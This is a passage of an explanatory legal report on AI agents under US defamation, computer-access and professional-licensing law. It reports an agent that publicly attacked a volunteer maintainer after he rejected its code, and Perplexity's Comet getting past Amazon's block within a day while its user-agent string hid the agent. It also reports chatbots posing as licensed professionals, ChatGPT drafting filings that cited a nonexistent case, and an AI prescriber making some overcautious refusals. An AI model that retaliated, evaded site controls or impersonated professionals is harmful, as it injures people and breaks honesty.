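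Courts have not settled the point, and the answer may depend on where the error came from. If an AI summary accurately repeats a false claim from a linked page, the company can argue that the information came from somebody else. In the Munich case the AI itself supplied the false connection, so that argument would be weak.

### Who is the speaker when an agent posts unprompted?

In February 2026 an AI agent submitted code to Matplotlib, a widely used free software project. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer, rejected the code, and the agent published a blog post attacking him by name. Most of the post was opinion about his motives, and US defamation law largely protects opinion. A false statement that he took bribes would not have been protected as opinion.

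The law would most likely treat the person who set up the agent as the speaker, because she gave it an account and let it post without review. Publication in defamation law can be negligent as well as intentional, so she can be a publisher of the post without having seen it. A court would ask whether she took reasonable care, which would be hard to show if she had told the agent to fight back against critics. Her position would be weaker still if she learned that the post was false and left it up.

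The developer of the underlying model may be a second speaker. When a user asks for a defamatory paragraph, the developer can argue that the user supplied the substance, but that argument is much weaker when the agent writes one nobody asked for. The person who set up the agent may claim in turn that the developer's model was the other "information content provider". Section 230 should not let each of them avoid liability by blaming the other, because two people can both be responsible "in part" for the same words.

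The website that hosted the post is the easiest defendant to identify, but section 230 normally protects it because somebody else's agent wrote the text. Shambaugh did not know who ran the agent when the post appeared. A claimant in his position may have to sue an unnamed defendant and ask a court to order the hosting company to reveal who opened the account.

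## Can a website forbid agents that its users have chosen?

A website can ban AI agents in its terms of service, try to block them, and close the accounts of customers who use them. It probably cannot use the federal hacking law against an agent's developer if the agent works through the customer's own browser. A federal appeals court reached that conclusion in August 2026 in *Amazon v. Perplexity*, the leading US case on agents that visit websites for their users.

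### How Comet shops on Amazon

In 2025, the AI company Perplexity released Comet, a web browser with an optional AI agent called the Assistant. Comet runs on the user's own computer. Suppose the student from the earlier examples signs in to Amazon through Comet and asks the Assistant to buy a laptop stand. Her browser requests a page from Amazon's servers and displays it. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers, where an AI system chooses the next step and sends back an instruction, such as to open the third search result. The Assistant follows the instruction in her browser, which requests the next page from Amazon. This continues until the stand is in her basket.

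The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that supported Perplexity, stressed in its *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026) that Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly and that the user's password stays on her computer. After she signs in, Amazon gives her browser a cookie, a unique code that the browser sends back with each request so that Amazon recognises her.

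Every browser also sends websites a line of text called a user-agent string, which identifies the visiting software. Comet's string did not indicate when the Assistant was active, so Amazon could not easily distinguish the Assistant's clicks from the student's. Amazon accuses Perplexity of disguising Comet as Chrome.

The dispute began in November 2024 over an earlier Perplexity feature, Buy with Pro, which placed orders through a few Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed. According to Amazon's lawyer (Kaba, 2025, *Demand to Cease and Desist*), Perplexity agreed to stop and to keep its agents out of Amazon's store until the companies had settled terms. Amazon noticed Comet in August 2025. Amazon alleges that it put up a technical barrier on 19 August and that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that got past it (PPC Land, *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access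 to marketplace*). The companies still dispute whether Perplexity knowingly altered the user-agent string after Amazon first blocked the Assistant.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over its AI shopping agent. Amazon argued that trespass is no less unlawful when it involves "code rather than a lockpick", according to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over 'Agentic' Shopping Tool* (2025). Perplexity accused Amazon of bullying.

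### What Amazon had to prove

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is mainly a criminal law, but it also lets a victim sue. Amazon had to prove that Perplexity:

1. intentionally accessed a computer;
2. did so without authorisation, or went beyond the access it was allowed;
3. obtained information as a result;
4. obtained it from a "protected computer", a term that covers almost any computer connected to the internet; and
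5. caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year.

Amazon also sued under California's similar computer access law. On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney in San Francisco ordered Perplexity to stop using Comet to shop on Amazon while the case continued (Bloomberg Law, *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity's AI Shopping Bots*, 2026). She had earlier indicated that the decision was a close call. She found strong evidence that Comet entered password-protected accounts with the user's permission but without Amazon's. She also thought that the many hours Amazon's employees had spent building tools to detect and block Comet easily met the $5,000 requirement. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended her order during Perplexity's appeal.

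Chesney's ruling depended heavily on authorisation, and the existing cases on that point favoured Amazon. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit reasoned that nobody needs permission to open a page that is available to everyone. But an Amazon account is behind a password, and the main precedent on such accounts was *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Power Ventures ran a website that let people see their contacts from several social networks in one place. During a promotion, it had messages sent to its users' friends inside Facebook, and it continued after Facebook sent it a letter demanding that it stop. The users had agreed to this, but the Ninth Circuit held that their agreement could not override Facebook's explicit refusal, and Amazon had also refused explicitly.

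Perplexity argued that Amazon's account holders had authorised Comet, as MediaPost's *Perplexity Battles Amazon Over Shopping Agent Ban* reports. Perplexity's better argument was that it had never accessed Amazon's computers. If the judges agreed, Amazon's claim would fail on its first element, and they would not need to consider the other four.

### Why the court decided that the user was the visitor

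At the June 2026 hearing, one judge worried about the "unintended consequences" of applying such an old statute to AI, according to Law360's *Amazon.com Services LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*. On 4 August the three judges lifted the injunction, and Judge Milan Smith (2026) gave their reasons in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*.

The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorisation. Smith cited a definition in the federal firearms law, under which "whoever" includes individuals, companies and other organisations, and a dictionary that defines the word as "the person who". Smith concluded that the Assistant was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". Perplexity could still be liable, because a company counts as a "whoever" and can break into a computer with a tool. The judges still had to decide whether Perplexity had used the Assistant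 to do that.

The Ninth Circuit took the meaning of "access" from *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). In that case, a Georgia police sergeant had accepted money to look up a licence plate in a database he was allowed to use for work. The Supreme Court held that he had not violated the CFAA, because he was entitled to enter that part of the system, even though his purpose was improper. The Court described access as "entering a computer system itself" or a particular part of it. The Ninth Circuit held that, under this definition, the user enters Amazon's system with the Assistant's help, and Perplexity does not enter it merely by receiving her screenshots and sending back instructions.

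Perplexity had compared Comet to Safari, arguing that nobody would say Apple visits Amazon when a customer shops there with Safari. Amazon replied that Safari only displays pages, whereas the Assistant navigates them on instructions from Perplexity. MLex's *Amazon files reply supporting injunction in US case against Perplexity AI* (2025) summarises Amazon's argument that the agent exists on Perplexity's system and does the sending and receiving, even if the traffic passes through the user's computer. On appeal, Amazon described the users as intermediaries, according to MediaPost's *Perplexity Presses Appeals Court To Scrap Amazon Ban*.

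Comet falls somewhere between two familiar cases. If a friend tells the student by telephone which button to press, only the student is using Amazon. If she lets the friend control her mouse remotely, most people would say that the friend is using Amazon too. The Assistant resembles the second case in that the student does not approve each click, but she chose the shop and the task, and she can stop the Assistant. Amazon's argument is more plausible than the Safari comparison suggests, though it is hard to call Comet a break-in when the account holder started it herself.

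The earlier cases did not settle the matter. In *Power Ventures* the court discussed only authorisation. It assumed that Power had accessed Facebook, and its description implied that Power itself had reached Facebook's servers. Perplexity relied on *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022), in which a trial judge found no unlawful access by UpVoice 2021, a browser extension that recorded data Facebook had already sent to users during their normal browsing. Smith accepted that the Assistant appeared to do more than collect data passively, so *BrandTotal* was not a perfect match either.

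He also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts interpret an ambiguous criminal statute in favour of the accused. The rule also applies in civil lawsuits under the CFAA, because the statute's words must mean the same thing in civil and criminal cases. Amazon's interpretation might have made the student an accomplice to Perplexity's supposed hacking, and the judges doubted that Congress wanted to make criminals of people who shop with Comet.

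The judges rejected the California claim for the same reason, but their explanation is less convincing. California's law also applies to someone who "causes" a computer to be accessed without permission. A company whose servers choose the next click might cause access even if it never enters the system itself. Smith replied only that the law still applies to the person who accesses the computer or causes the access, and that this person was the user.

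Amazon's evidence of harm was also weak. Amazon had warned that the Assistant "may not select the best price", but customers might blame the Assistant they had chosen rather than Amazon. Only one of the security risks in its expert's declaration involved a shopping website, and that website was not Amazon.

### What the decision left open

The holding covers only the Assistant's visits to Amazon on the evidence then before the court. The judges did not decide whether Perplexity had authorisation, whether Amazon had suffered the required kind of loss, or whether Perplexity could be liable in tort. They also left open whether a developer with more control over its agent could itself access Amazon's servers. In a footnote, they added that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service.

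ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) concludes that an agent's technical design may matter a great deal. If a developer ran the browser on its own servers and signed in to Amazon from there with the student's password, its computers would contact Amazon directly, as Power's apparently contacted Facebook. Buy with Pro would have been even riskier because Perplexity also managed the accounts. The student might notice no difference between these products and Comet, and Amazon's objections would be much the same, but developers at least know that they can reduce their risk by running the agent on the user's own computer.

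Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, expects this test to produce inconsistent results and high defence costs. In comments published with *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), he recalls *Ticketmaster v. RMG*, a 2007 case about software that bought tickets automatically. As he understands the facts, RMG gave the software to ticket brokers but also passed their purchase requests through internet addresses linked to RMG. Ticketmaster won against RMG on several legal theories, and the BOTS Act now covers some of this conduct. Goldman asks whether Ticketmaster would have to sue the brokers today, or whether Amazon should be able to beat Perplexity on some other theory.

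Courts outside the Ninth Circuit could also disagree with it. In 2024 a Delaware jury found that Booking.com had violated the CFAA by inducing another company to access parts of Ryanair's website without authorisation. The judge overturned the verdict in January 2025 because Ryanair had not proved $5,000 of loss. If a company can be liable for inducing someone else's access, it matters less whose computer contacted the website. The argument would still be hard to use against Perplexity, because the student is allowed to use her own account.

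Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, calling Comet "uniquely reckless" (Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The Software & Information Industry Association supported the request, arguing that the judges had overlooked evidence of Perplexity's control over the Assistant and had created "profound uncertainty" about when an operator is responsible for its agent (MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI*, 2026). The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

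Amazon filed an amended complaint in the trial court on 21 September. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon now relies more on contract law than on hacking law, and accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something inconsistent with what Perplexity's own servers did. If Amazon proves that those servers had a larger role than the judges believed, the August decision may no longer protect Perplexity.

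### Should a website be able to refuse?

Amazon wants agents to identify themselves and to respect a shop's decision to refuse them. Its spokesperson compared agents to food delivery apps and online travel agencies, which she said must respect the choices of restaurants and airlines. But restaurants had trouble enforcing those choices under existing law, and California passed a statute in 2020 that requires delivery apps to get a restaurant's agreement first.

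Amazon also has a security argument. Kaba cites reports that attackers could use a malicious link to make Comet steal its user's data, and argues that a shop cannot manage such risks if it does not know an agent is present. He adds that Comet does not offer customers the option to add products to an existing delivery, an option that can speed up delivery and reduce the number of shipments.

Amazon also has commercial reasons. EMARKETER's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises* notes that agents threaten its advertising income, since a shopper who sends one may never look at the sponsored products. The e-commerce analyst Scot Wingo, quoted in Modern Retail's *The Amazon Effect* (2025), thinks Amazon wants to be the "front door" of online shopping. Amazon launched its own AI agents in 2025. Other industries have a stake too, and trade associations for retailers,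 airlines and news publishers filed briefs in the appeal.

EFF objected that Amazon's interpretation of the CFAA would give companies "veto power" over how people use public information on their websites, and warned that website owners could use the law against competitors. Congress passed the first version of the CFAA in 1984, when lawmakers were worried about break-ins like the one in the film *WarGames*, in which a teenager hacks into a military computer. EFF thinks a law against break-ins is a poor way to decide which shopping tools people may use.

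The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University were more concerned about journalists and researchers. The ACLU's *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) argues that automated tools are often the only practical way to investigate large platforms. The Knight Institute's *Amicus Brief* explains that many of these tools need access to accounts that volunteers have agreed to share. For example, the news organisation The Markup paid people to use a special browser that recorded what Facebook showed them. If a platform's objection overrides its users' consent, Facebook could make such an investigation a federal crime by objecting to it.

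That is a strong argument against using the CFAA, but it does not give agents a general right to use websites. A shop can have good reasons for wanting to know that software is placing an order. However, an agent that identifies itself is easy to block, and the shop may block it because the agent is insecure or because it finds cheaper products elsewhere. Developers will be reluctant to identify their agents if doing so is likely to get them blocked.

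### Could the user be liable instead?

The Ninth Circuit rejected Amazon's theory partly to protect Perplexity's customers from criminal liability, but its reading makes those customers the people who access Amazon. Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring hacking claims against them.

The student's best defence is that she has authorisation, since she is using her own account. The Ninth Circuit held in *Power Ventures* that breaking a website's terms does not by itself violate the CFAA. Her defence would be weaker if Amazon closed her account and told her not to return, and her agent then shopped there under another name. Even then, she seems very unlikely to be prosecuted for buying a laptop stand.

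She faces more legal risk under contract law. Goldman worries that websites will respond with more contractual barriers, and that people could face serious legal claims for not checking whether every service they visit allows their software. But he also acknowledges that Amazon made its wishes clear, and that operators sometimes need legal backing to keep out hostile visitors. He doubts any rule can avoid both problems.

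### What the terms of service can do

Many large platforms restrict automated access in their terms. Amazon's Conditions of Use prohibit "data mining, robots, or similar" tools, as quoted in The Decoder's *A court battle over Perplexity's Comet agent*. Kaba reports that the Conditions also contain Agent Terms, which require AI agents to identify themselves. In February 2026, eBay revised its user agreement so that its ban on automated access without permission expressly covers "buy-for-me agents" and "LLM-driven bots". LinkedIn prohibits "bots or other unauthorized automated methods" of using its service.

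These clauses bind only people who have agreed to them. US courts usually enforce terms when a user clicks a button beside a clear notice that clicking means agreeing. Courts are much less willing to enforce terms that a website only links to at the bottom of a page. In *Berman v. Freedom Financial Network* (2022), the Ninth Circuit refused to enforce terms because the notice was in tiny grey type.

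The student probably accepted Amazon's terms when she opened her account. If Amazon added the rules on agents later, it would have to show that she received adequate notice of the change. Amazon failed to show this in *Jackson v. Amazon* (2023), and the same court would not apply revised terms to a delivery driver. A warning on the screen would help Amazon prove notice, but perhaps not if only the Assistant processed it. Terms may have less effect on a visitor who never signs in. In 2024 a federal judge held that Meta's terms did not prohibit Bright Data, a data company, from collecting public information while logged out.

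The student's agreement with Amazon does not bind Perplexity. Amazon could argue that Perplexity accepted the same terms when it opened accounts for Buy with Pro, but Amazon would have to show that those terms covered what Comet did later. Amazon could also sue for interference with contract, a tort claim, alleging that Perplexity knowingly induced customers to break their agreements. Another tort, trespass to chattels, covers interference with someone's physical property, including servers. In 2003, California's Supreme Court limited it to intrusions that damage a computer or impair how it works, and an agent that loads a few product pages does neither.

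A developer can win under the CFAA and still lose under contract law. In April 2022, the Ninth Circuit sided with hiQ, a company that collected data from public LinkedIn profiles. That November, a trial judge ruled that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. hiQ then accepted a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban on collecting LinkedIn's data.

A customer would usually owe much less. Contract damages compensate for a loss, and the student paid full price for her laptop stand. Amazon might point to advertisements she never saw or to the cost of detecting agents, but it would struggle to show how much of that cost was due to her. A company's terms can set the sum owed for a breach, but courts will not enforce a sum that works as a penalty. The social network X demands $15,000 per million posts from anyone who accesses more than a million in 24 hours, which an ordinary user's assistant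 would never do.

### Closing accounts and blocking agents

Amazon can close a customer's account faster than it can sue her, and it doesn't need a judge's approval. She could lose a paid membership, her order history and access to e-books, which would probably worry her more than a claim for a few dollars. But Amazon would also lose a customer who was trying to buy something. Companies can use the same power against public-interest research. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying its political advertisements with a tool that volunteers had installed.

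A website can use a technical block to exclude an agent without excluding the customer who uses it, if the website can recognise the agent. The simplest method is a file called robots.txt, which lists the automated visitors a website wants to keep out. EMARKETER reports that Amazon used it against two of OpenAI's tools, but the file is not legally binding and a bot can ignore it. The website also needs to know a visitor's name to list it. Amazon could not list Muse, an AI assistant that Meta launched in September 2026, because Muse had no user-agent name of its own, according to *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (Manic, 2026).

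Amazon had asked Meta to remove its store from Muse, and Meta had declined. On 20 September Amazon began blocking Muse and telling its users that continued access by "an unauthorized AI agent" violated the Conditions of Use. Constantin reports that Amazon accused Muse of failing to identify itself and of apparently storing customers' login details. Meta had said at launch that Muse cannot see passwords or payment methods. Amazon plans to block agents from Google and OpenAI too, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026).

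A website can block an agent immediately, but the block may not last. Comet got past Amazon's within a day. Stricter detection can also lock out human customers whose browsing looks automated. A lawsuit takes much longer, but a court order could stop a developer from rewriting its software to get around each new block. The August decision makes such an order harder to get, so large websites are likely to rely more on blocking and on deals with developers. Senator Warner's proposed AI AGENT Act could weaken the websites' position by giving users a right to appoint an agent on large platforms.

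## Does an agent need a licence to give legal, medical or therapeutic help?

An AI agent can give general information about law or health without anyone holding a licence. If it applies that information to one person's problem, the company behind it may be practising a profession without a licence, but US courts have barely begun to decide when. Meanwhile, Utah has waived its rules so that AI can renew prescriptions, and Illinois has banned AI therapy.

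Licensing laws allow only licence holders to do certain things, such as prescribe drugs or represent people in court, and punish anyone else who does them. Applicants usually have to train, pass exams and show good character, and a court or licensing board can later take the licence away. Software cannot hold a licence, even if it can pass the exams. A court therefore has to decide whether the software's output counts as practising the profession and, if so, who is practising.

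### When legal information becomes legal advice

States define the practice of law broadly. The Illinois Supreme Court's 1933 definition covers preparing court papers and other legal documents, managing lawsuits for clients, and "all advice to clients" on legal matters. Courts usually narrow such definitions by separating general information from advice about a particular person's situation. If the student's landlord keeps her deposit, a web page that explains how long landlords have to return deposits gives her general information, while an assistant that reads her lease, tells her to sue and drafts the claim is doing a lawyer's work.

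The student may do that work for herself, because people can represent themselves in court. Outside small claims courts, however, a company generally has to appear through a lawyer, so the ink shop would need one to file what its agent had written.

Courts faced similar questions over books and form-filling software. In 1967 New York's highest court let Norman Dacey sell *How to Avoid Probate!*, a book of forms and instructions, because he was not advising any particular reader. In 1999 a federal judge in Texas banned Quicken Family Lawyer, a program that produced legal documents from users' answers to questions. The Texas legislature quickly exempted software with a clear statement that it is not a substitute for a lawyer, and an appeals court lifted the ban.

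The closest precedent for AI agents is probably *In re Reynoso* (2007). A website charged people to prepare their bankruptcy papers. Its software decided where to put each piece of information, chose which property the customer could protect from creditors and added the legal citations. The Ninth Circuit held that the company behind the website had practised law, even though customers dealt only with software. An AI agent can exercise far more judgment than that website did. For a student in a dispute with a landlord, it could choose the legal claim, email the landlord and negotiate a settlement, and many states treat negotiating for someone else as practising law. The FTC's case against DoNotPay did not settle whether an agent needs a licence for this work, because it concerned the company's advertising.

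### Nippon Life's suit against OpenAI

In January 2024 Graciela Dela Torre settled a dispute with Nippon Life Insurance Company of America over disability benefits. She gave up all related claims, and the court permanently dismissed her case. A year later she wanted to reopen it, but her lawyer told her she couldn't. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) gives the insurer's account of what happened next. Dela Torre uploaded the lawyer's messages to ChatGPT and asked whether he had "gaslit" her. ChatGPT said he had. She fired her lawyers and used ChatGPT to write a motion to reopen the case and then dozens of other filings, one of which cited a nonexistent case.

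The insurer sued OpenAI in a federal court in Chicago in March 2026. Nippon Life (2026) accuses OpenAI of practising law without a licence, inducing Dela Torre to break the settlement and helping her abuse the court process. It wants $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages, according to *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT*. OpenAI has asked the judge to end the case, arguing that the insurer should pursue the people who misuse ChatGPT (Law360's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al* (2026)). The case was still pending on 9 October 2026.

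OpenAI describes ChatGPT as a helpful tool that "advances access to justice", but also as a system that predicts words and cannot know or intend anything. Kalish accuses the company of wanting the benefits of two conflicting descriptions. They are easier to reconcile than he suggests, since a tool can produce a good legal brief without intending anything. Intent also matters less to the licensing claim than to the other two claims. The Illinois statute, as Nippon Life quotes it, forbids unlicensed people to practise law "either directly or indirectly" and does not mention intent.

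It is harder to decide who was practising law. In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, the Ninth Circuit treated an AI shopping assistant as its user's tool. If the Chicago judge sees ChatGPT the same way, Dela Torre wrote her own court papers, which the law allows. Nippon Life argues that a company is responsible for the tools it makes. *Reynoso* partly supports this, because the website's customers also filed papers in their own names. But the website sold a legal service and advertised its expertise, whereas OpenAI sells a general-purpose chatbot.

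The insurer points out that OpenAI's terms did not prohibit people from using ChatGPT for tailored legal advice until 29 October 2025, months after Dela Torre began using it. A ban in the terms might help OpenAI show that it does not offer legal services, but it would help less if ChatGPT still drafts lawsuits for anyone who asks. Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* argues that the difference between legal information and unauthorised practice depends on how a company designs its system, not on accuracy or disclaimers.

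The insurer has two further difficulties. First, it sued under a law written for unlicensed individuals, although a separate Illinois law of 1917 bans corporations from providing legal services. Kalish calls the 1917 law the "obvious fit", so AI companies might still be exposed to it if OpenAI wins. Second, the insurer was Dela Torre's opponent, not a client who received bad advice. In 1841 the Illinois Supreme Court explained that the licensing rule protected litigants from the ignorance of "pretenders". OpenAI can argue that the rule was never meant to protect the other side, even if that side had to pay lawyers to answer the filings.

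### When medical software counts as a device

In medicine, state laws determine who may diagnose, treat and prescribe, while the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical products under federal law. A doctor needs a state licence, whereas a heart monitor needs FDA approval instead. An AI agent that examines a patient's symptoms and prescribes a drug resembles both.

Federal law defines a medical device partly by its purpose. Software can be a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, and the maker may then need the FDA's permission to sell it. In 2016 Congress excluded some software that helps health professionals make decisions. According to FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the software must meet four conditions:

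1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals from laboratory tests or sensors.
2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or published treatment guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional and does not replace that person's judgment.
4. It lets the professional check the reasons for a recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

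Suppose a program reads a patient's symptoms and recent hospital stays and suggests one antibiotic for her doctor to consider. The FDA's 2022 guidance was stricter about programs that offer a single recommendation. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that the agency will no longer regulate such programs as devices if only one option is clinically appropriate and they meet the other conditions. If the program sends the same suggestion straight to the patient, it is a device. Software for urgent decisions is also not exempt, because a doctor would have no time to check its reasoning.

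The guidance is not binding, and the FDA chooses not to enforce device rules against some low-risk software for patients. The FDA's approach still favours agents that assist a doctor over agents that replace one. General-purpose chatbots are harder to classify, because their makers can say the chatbots are not intended for medical use, even if millions of people ask them about symptoms. MedTech Dive reports that no medical device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way.

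State practice laws don't depend on the maker's intention in the same way, which may explain why a recent lawsuit uses their language. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a claim by the parents of a woman who died after ChatGPT allegedly gave her a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure medicine. They say ChatGPT was in effect practising medicine without a licence.

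In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI that considered making device rules more like licensing. According to *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026), one idea is to assess an AI system roughly as a state assesses a doctor, with tests of clinical knowledge, supervised practice and periodic re-evaluation. Scrutiny would increase with the system's autonomy and with the harm a wrong answer could cause. Lenz, a specialist in device regulation, thinks much of this is ordinary product testing under new names.

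FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that it does not propose any policy, and it leaves open whether the agency has the legal power to carry out its ideas. Some lawyers doubt that the FDA's authority extends to devices that can do a doctor's job, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that health care providers want the FDA to make developers responsible for the safety and performance of these devices.

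### Utah's trial of AI prescriptions

In January 2026 Utah began letting Doctronic's AI system renew prescriptions. State law reserves prescribing for licensed professionals, but Utah has a "regulatory sandbox" that lets officials waive state rules for companies that want to test AI. According to Healthesystems' *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Pilot* (2026), patients upload identification and a selfie and pay a $4 fee. The AI asks about their medical history and checks a pharmacy database for a valid prescription. It then sends the renewal to a pharmacy or refers the patient to one of Doctronic's doctors.

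The trial covers about 190 drugs for common conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the AI can renew a prescription for up to 90 days, but it cannot start a new drug, change a treatment or handle controlled substances. A doctor reviews every request in the first phase, which includes 250 patients according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). In the second phase, Doctronic will check only a 10% sample.

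Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two approved the renewal 97% of the time. The AI declined to renew in the other 28%, and doctors thought nearly a third of those refusals were too cautious.

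These figures are encouraging for such a narrow task, but the sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors. Agreement is also a weak measure of safety, since a doctor who sees the AI's recommendation first may be inclined to accept it. A more useful measure would be how patients fared compared with people whose doctors renewed their prescriptions as usual. About three months into the trial, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said that nobody had reported a serious safety incident and that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. The state has since started an independent review.

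Utah's medical licensing board learned of the trial from the news. Eleven of its members asked the state to halt it, warning that some of the drugs can have side effects or interact with other medicines, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). The trial continued, and the state set up a joint working group with the board.

A state can waive only its own rules, and federal law requires prescriptions to come from a "practitioner licensed by law" to administer the drug. Utah could argue that this lets states decide who counts as a practitioner, but it is not clear that an agreement suspending a licensing rule counts as a licence. A bill introduced in Congress in 2025 would let AI qualify as a practitioner if a state authorised it and the FDA had cleared it, which suggests that its sponsor doubted that existing law already allowed this.

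Medical device law is a separate problem from licensing. Doctronic's executives regard their AI as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. That argument works only because of Utah's waiver. In a state without one, a company that said its software was practising medicine would be admitting to an offence. The executives would not tell the Associated Press whether they had sought the FDA's permission. For now, the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

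Utah has since gone further, with a one-year trial in which an app from Nolla Health issues first prescriptions for acne creams (*Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026). A doctor approves each prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the app prescribes on its own and a doctor reviews its decisions daily. After that, doctors review a sample once a week. The app can choose only from treatments approved in advance, and the company says clinicians have agreed with more than 96% of the app's recommendations.

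Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, asks whether the app is a medical device and, if so, whether the FDA authorised it. It looks like a medical device under the FDA's guidance, because it deals directly with patients and analyses photographs of their faces. The FDA counts any image as medical if software analyses it for a medical purpose. However, the risk from an acne cream is low, so the FDA may decide not to pursue the app.

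### Illinois's ban on AI therapy

Illinois took the opposite approach in August 2025 with the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act. The Act bars individuals and companies from offering therapy to the public, "including through the use of Internet-based artificial intelligence", unless a licensed professional conducts it. Licensed therapists may use AI for tasks such as scheduling and, with the client's consent, keeping records of sessions. They may not let AI make therapeutic decisions or talk to clients as a therapist would. The state can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation.

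This wording puts the duty on the company that offers the service, so nobody has to decide whether the software or its user is practising, which is the main difficulty in the Nippon Life case. The Act is less clear about what counts as therapy. It defines therapy as services to "diagnose, treat, or improve" someone's mental or behavioural health, which could cover much ordinary encouragement. It exempts peer support, religious counselling, and self-help materials that do not claim to be therapy. If the student tells a general-purpose assistant about her panic attacks, and it guides her for weeks through exercises that a therapist might use, the developer would say that it never offered therapy. The state could reply that the service was treating her, whatever the developer called it.

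Other states have focused on chatbots that present themselves as licensed professionals. A California law in force since January 2026 bars AI companies from using titles or phrases that falsely imply, in advertising or in the AI's output, that care comes from a licensed health professional. The state's licensing boards can enforce it. In August 2025 the Texas attorney general began investigating Meta and Character.AI, which lets users chat with invented characters, alleging that chatbots had impersonated licensed mental health professionals and made up qualifications. A New York bill would let users sue over chatbots that pose as licensed professionals.

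California's approach protects people from being misled about who is helping them, while Illinois also tries to protect them from bad help. A false claim to have a licence is easier to prove than unlicensed therapy, because an investigator can ask a chatbot whether it has a licence and save the answer. But a developer can comply with a ban on such claims by training the chatbot to say that it is not a therapist, without changing how it treats a distressed user.

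### Should states enforce these laws against AI companies?

The strongest reason to enforce licensing laws is that a professional has to answer for bad advice. Dela Torre's lawyer gave her an unwelcome answer that was apparently correct. A lawyer who had filed dozens of baseless motions for her would have risked fines and disbarment. ChatGPT had no licence to lose, and its maker says the user is responsible. Licensing also tests competence before anyone gets hurt, while a lawsuit comes afterwards. Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, told the Associated Press that Utah had in effect given a medical licence to something that is not human. He does not oppose AI prescribing, but thinks it should have to meet standards as rigorous as those for doctors.

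The strongest objection to a ban is that many people would otherwise get no help. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the US, estimated in 2022 that low-income Americans get inadequate or no legal help with 92% of their substantial civil legal problems. People without lawyers are already using AI. Kalish cites two studies that found signs of AI writing in more than 18% of their court filings. A ban would not give them lawyers, but it would spare some opponents and judges the work of dealing with filings that should never have been made.

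There is also some evidence that AI can treat people effectively. In a trial published in 2025, researchers at Dartmouth College gave adults with mental health problems access to Therabot, a therapy chatbot they had built. Participants with depression reported an average drop of 51% in their symptoms, considerably more than the drop among people on a waiting list. Clinicians monitored the conversations and could step in, so the trial provides little evidence about how an unsupervised chatbot would perform. But it suggests that a ban on AI therapy could deprive some people of treatment that works, particularly if they cannot afford a therapist.

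Critics also suspect that professions use licensing to keep out competitors. The rules on legal practice spread to companies after lawyers began losing business to them in the late nineteenth century. In North Carolina, practising dentists held most of the seats on the dental board. Dentists complained that other businesses were whitening teeth for less, and the board sent those businesses dozens of letters warning them to stop. In 2015 the US Supreme Court held that the board was not automatically immune from antitrust law, because the state had not actively supervised it. Utah instead gave oversight of the Doctronic trial to five AI specialists, none of whom is a doctor. They have no business to protect from an AI prescriber, but they are less likely than a doctor to notice a dangerous renewal.

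## Do securities rules cover agents that advise and trade?

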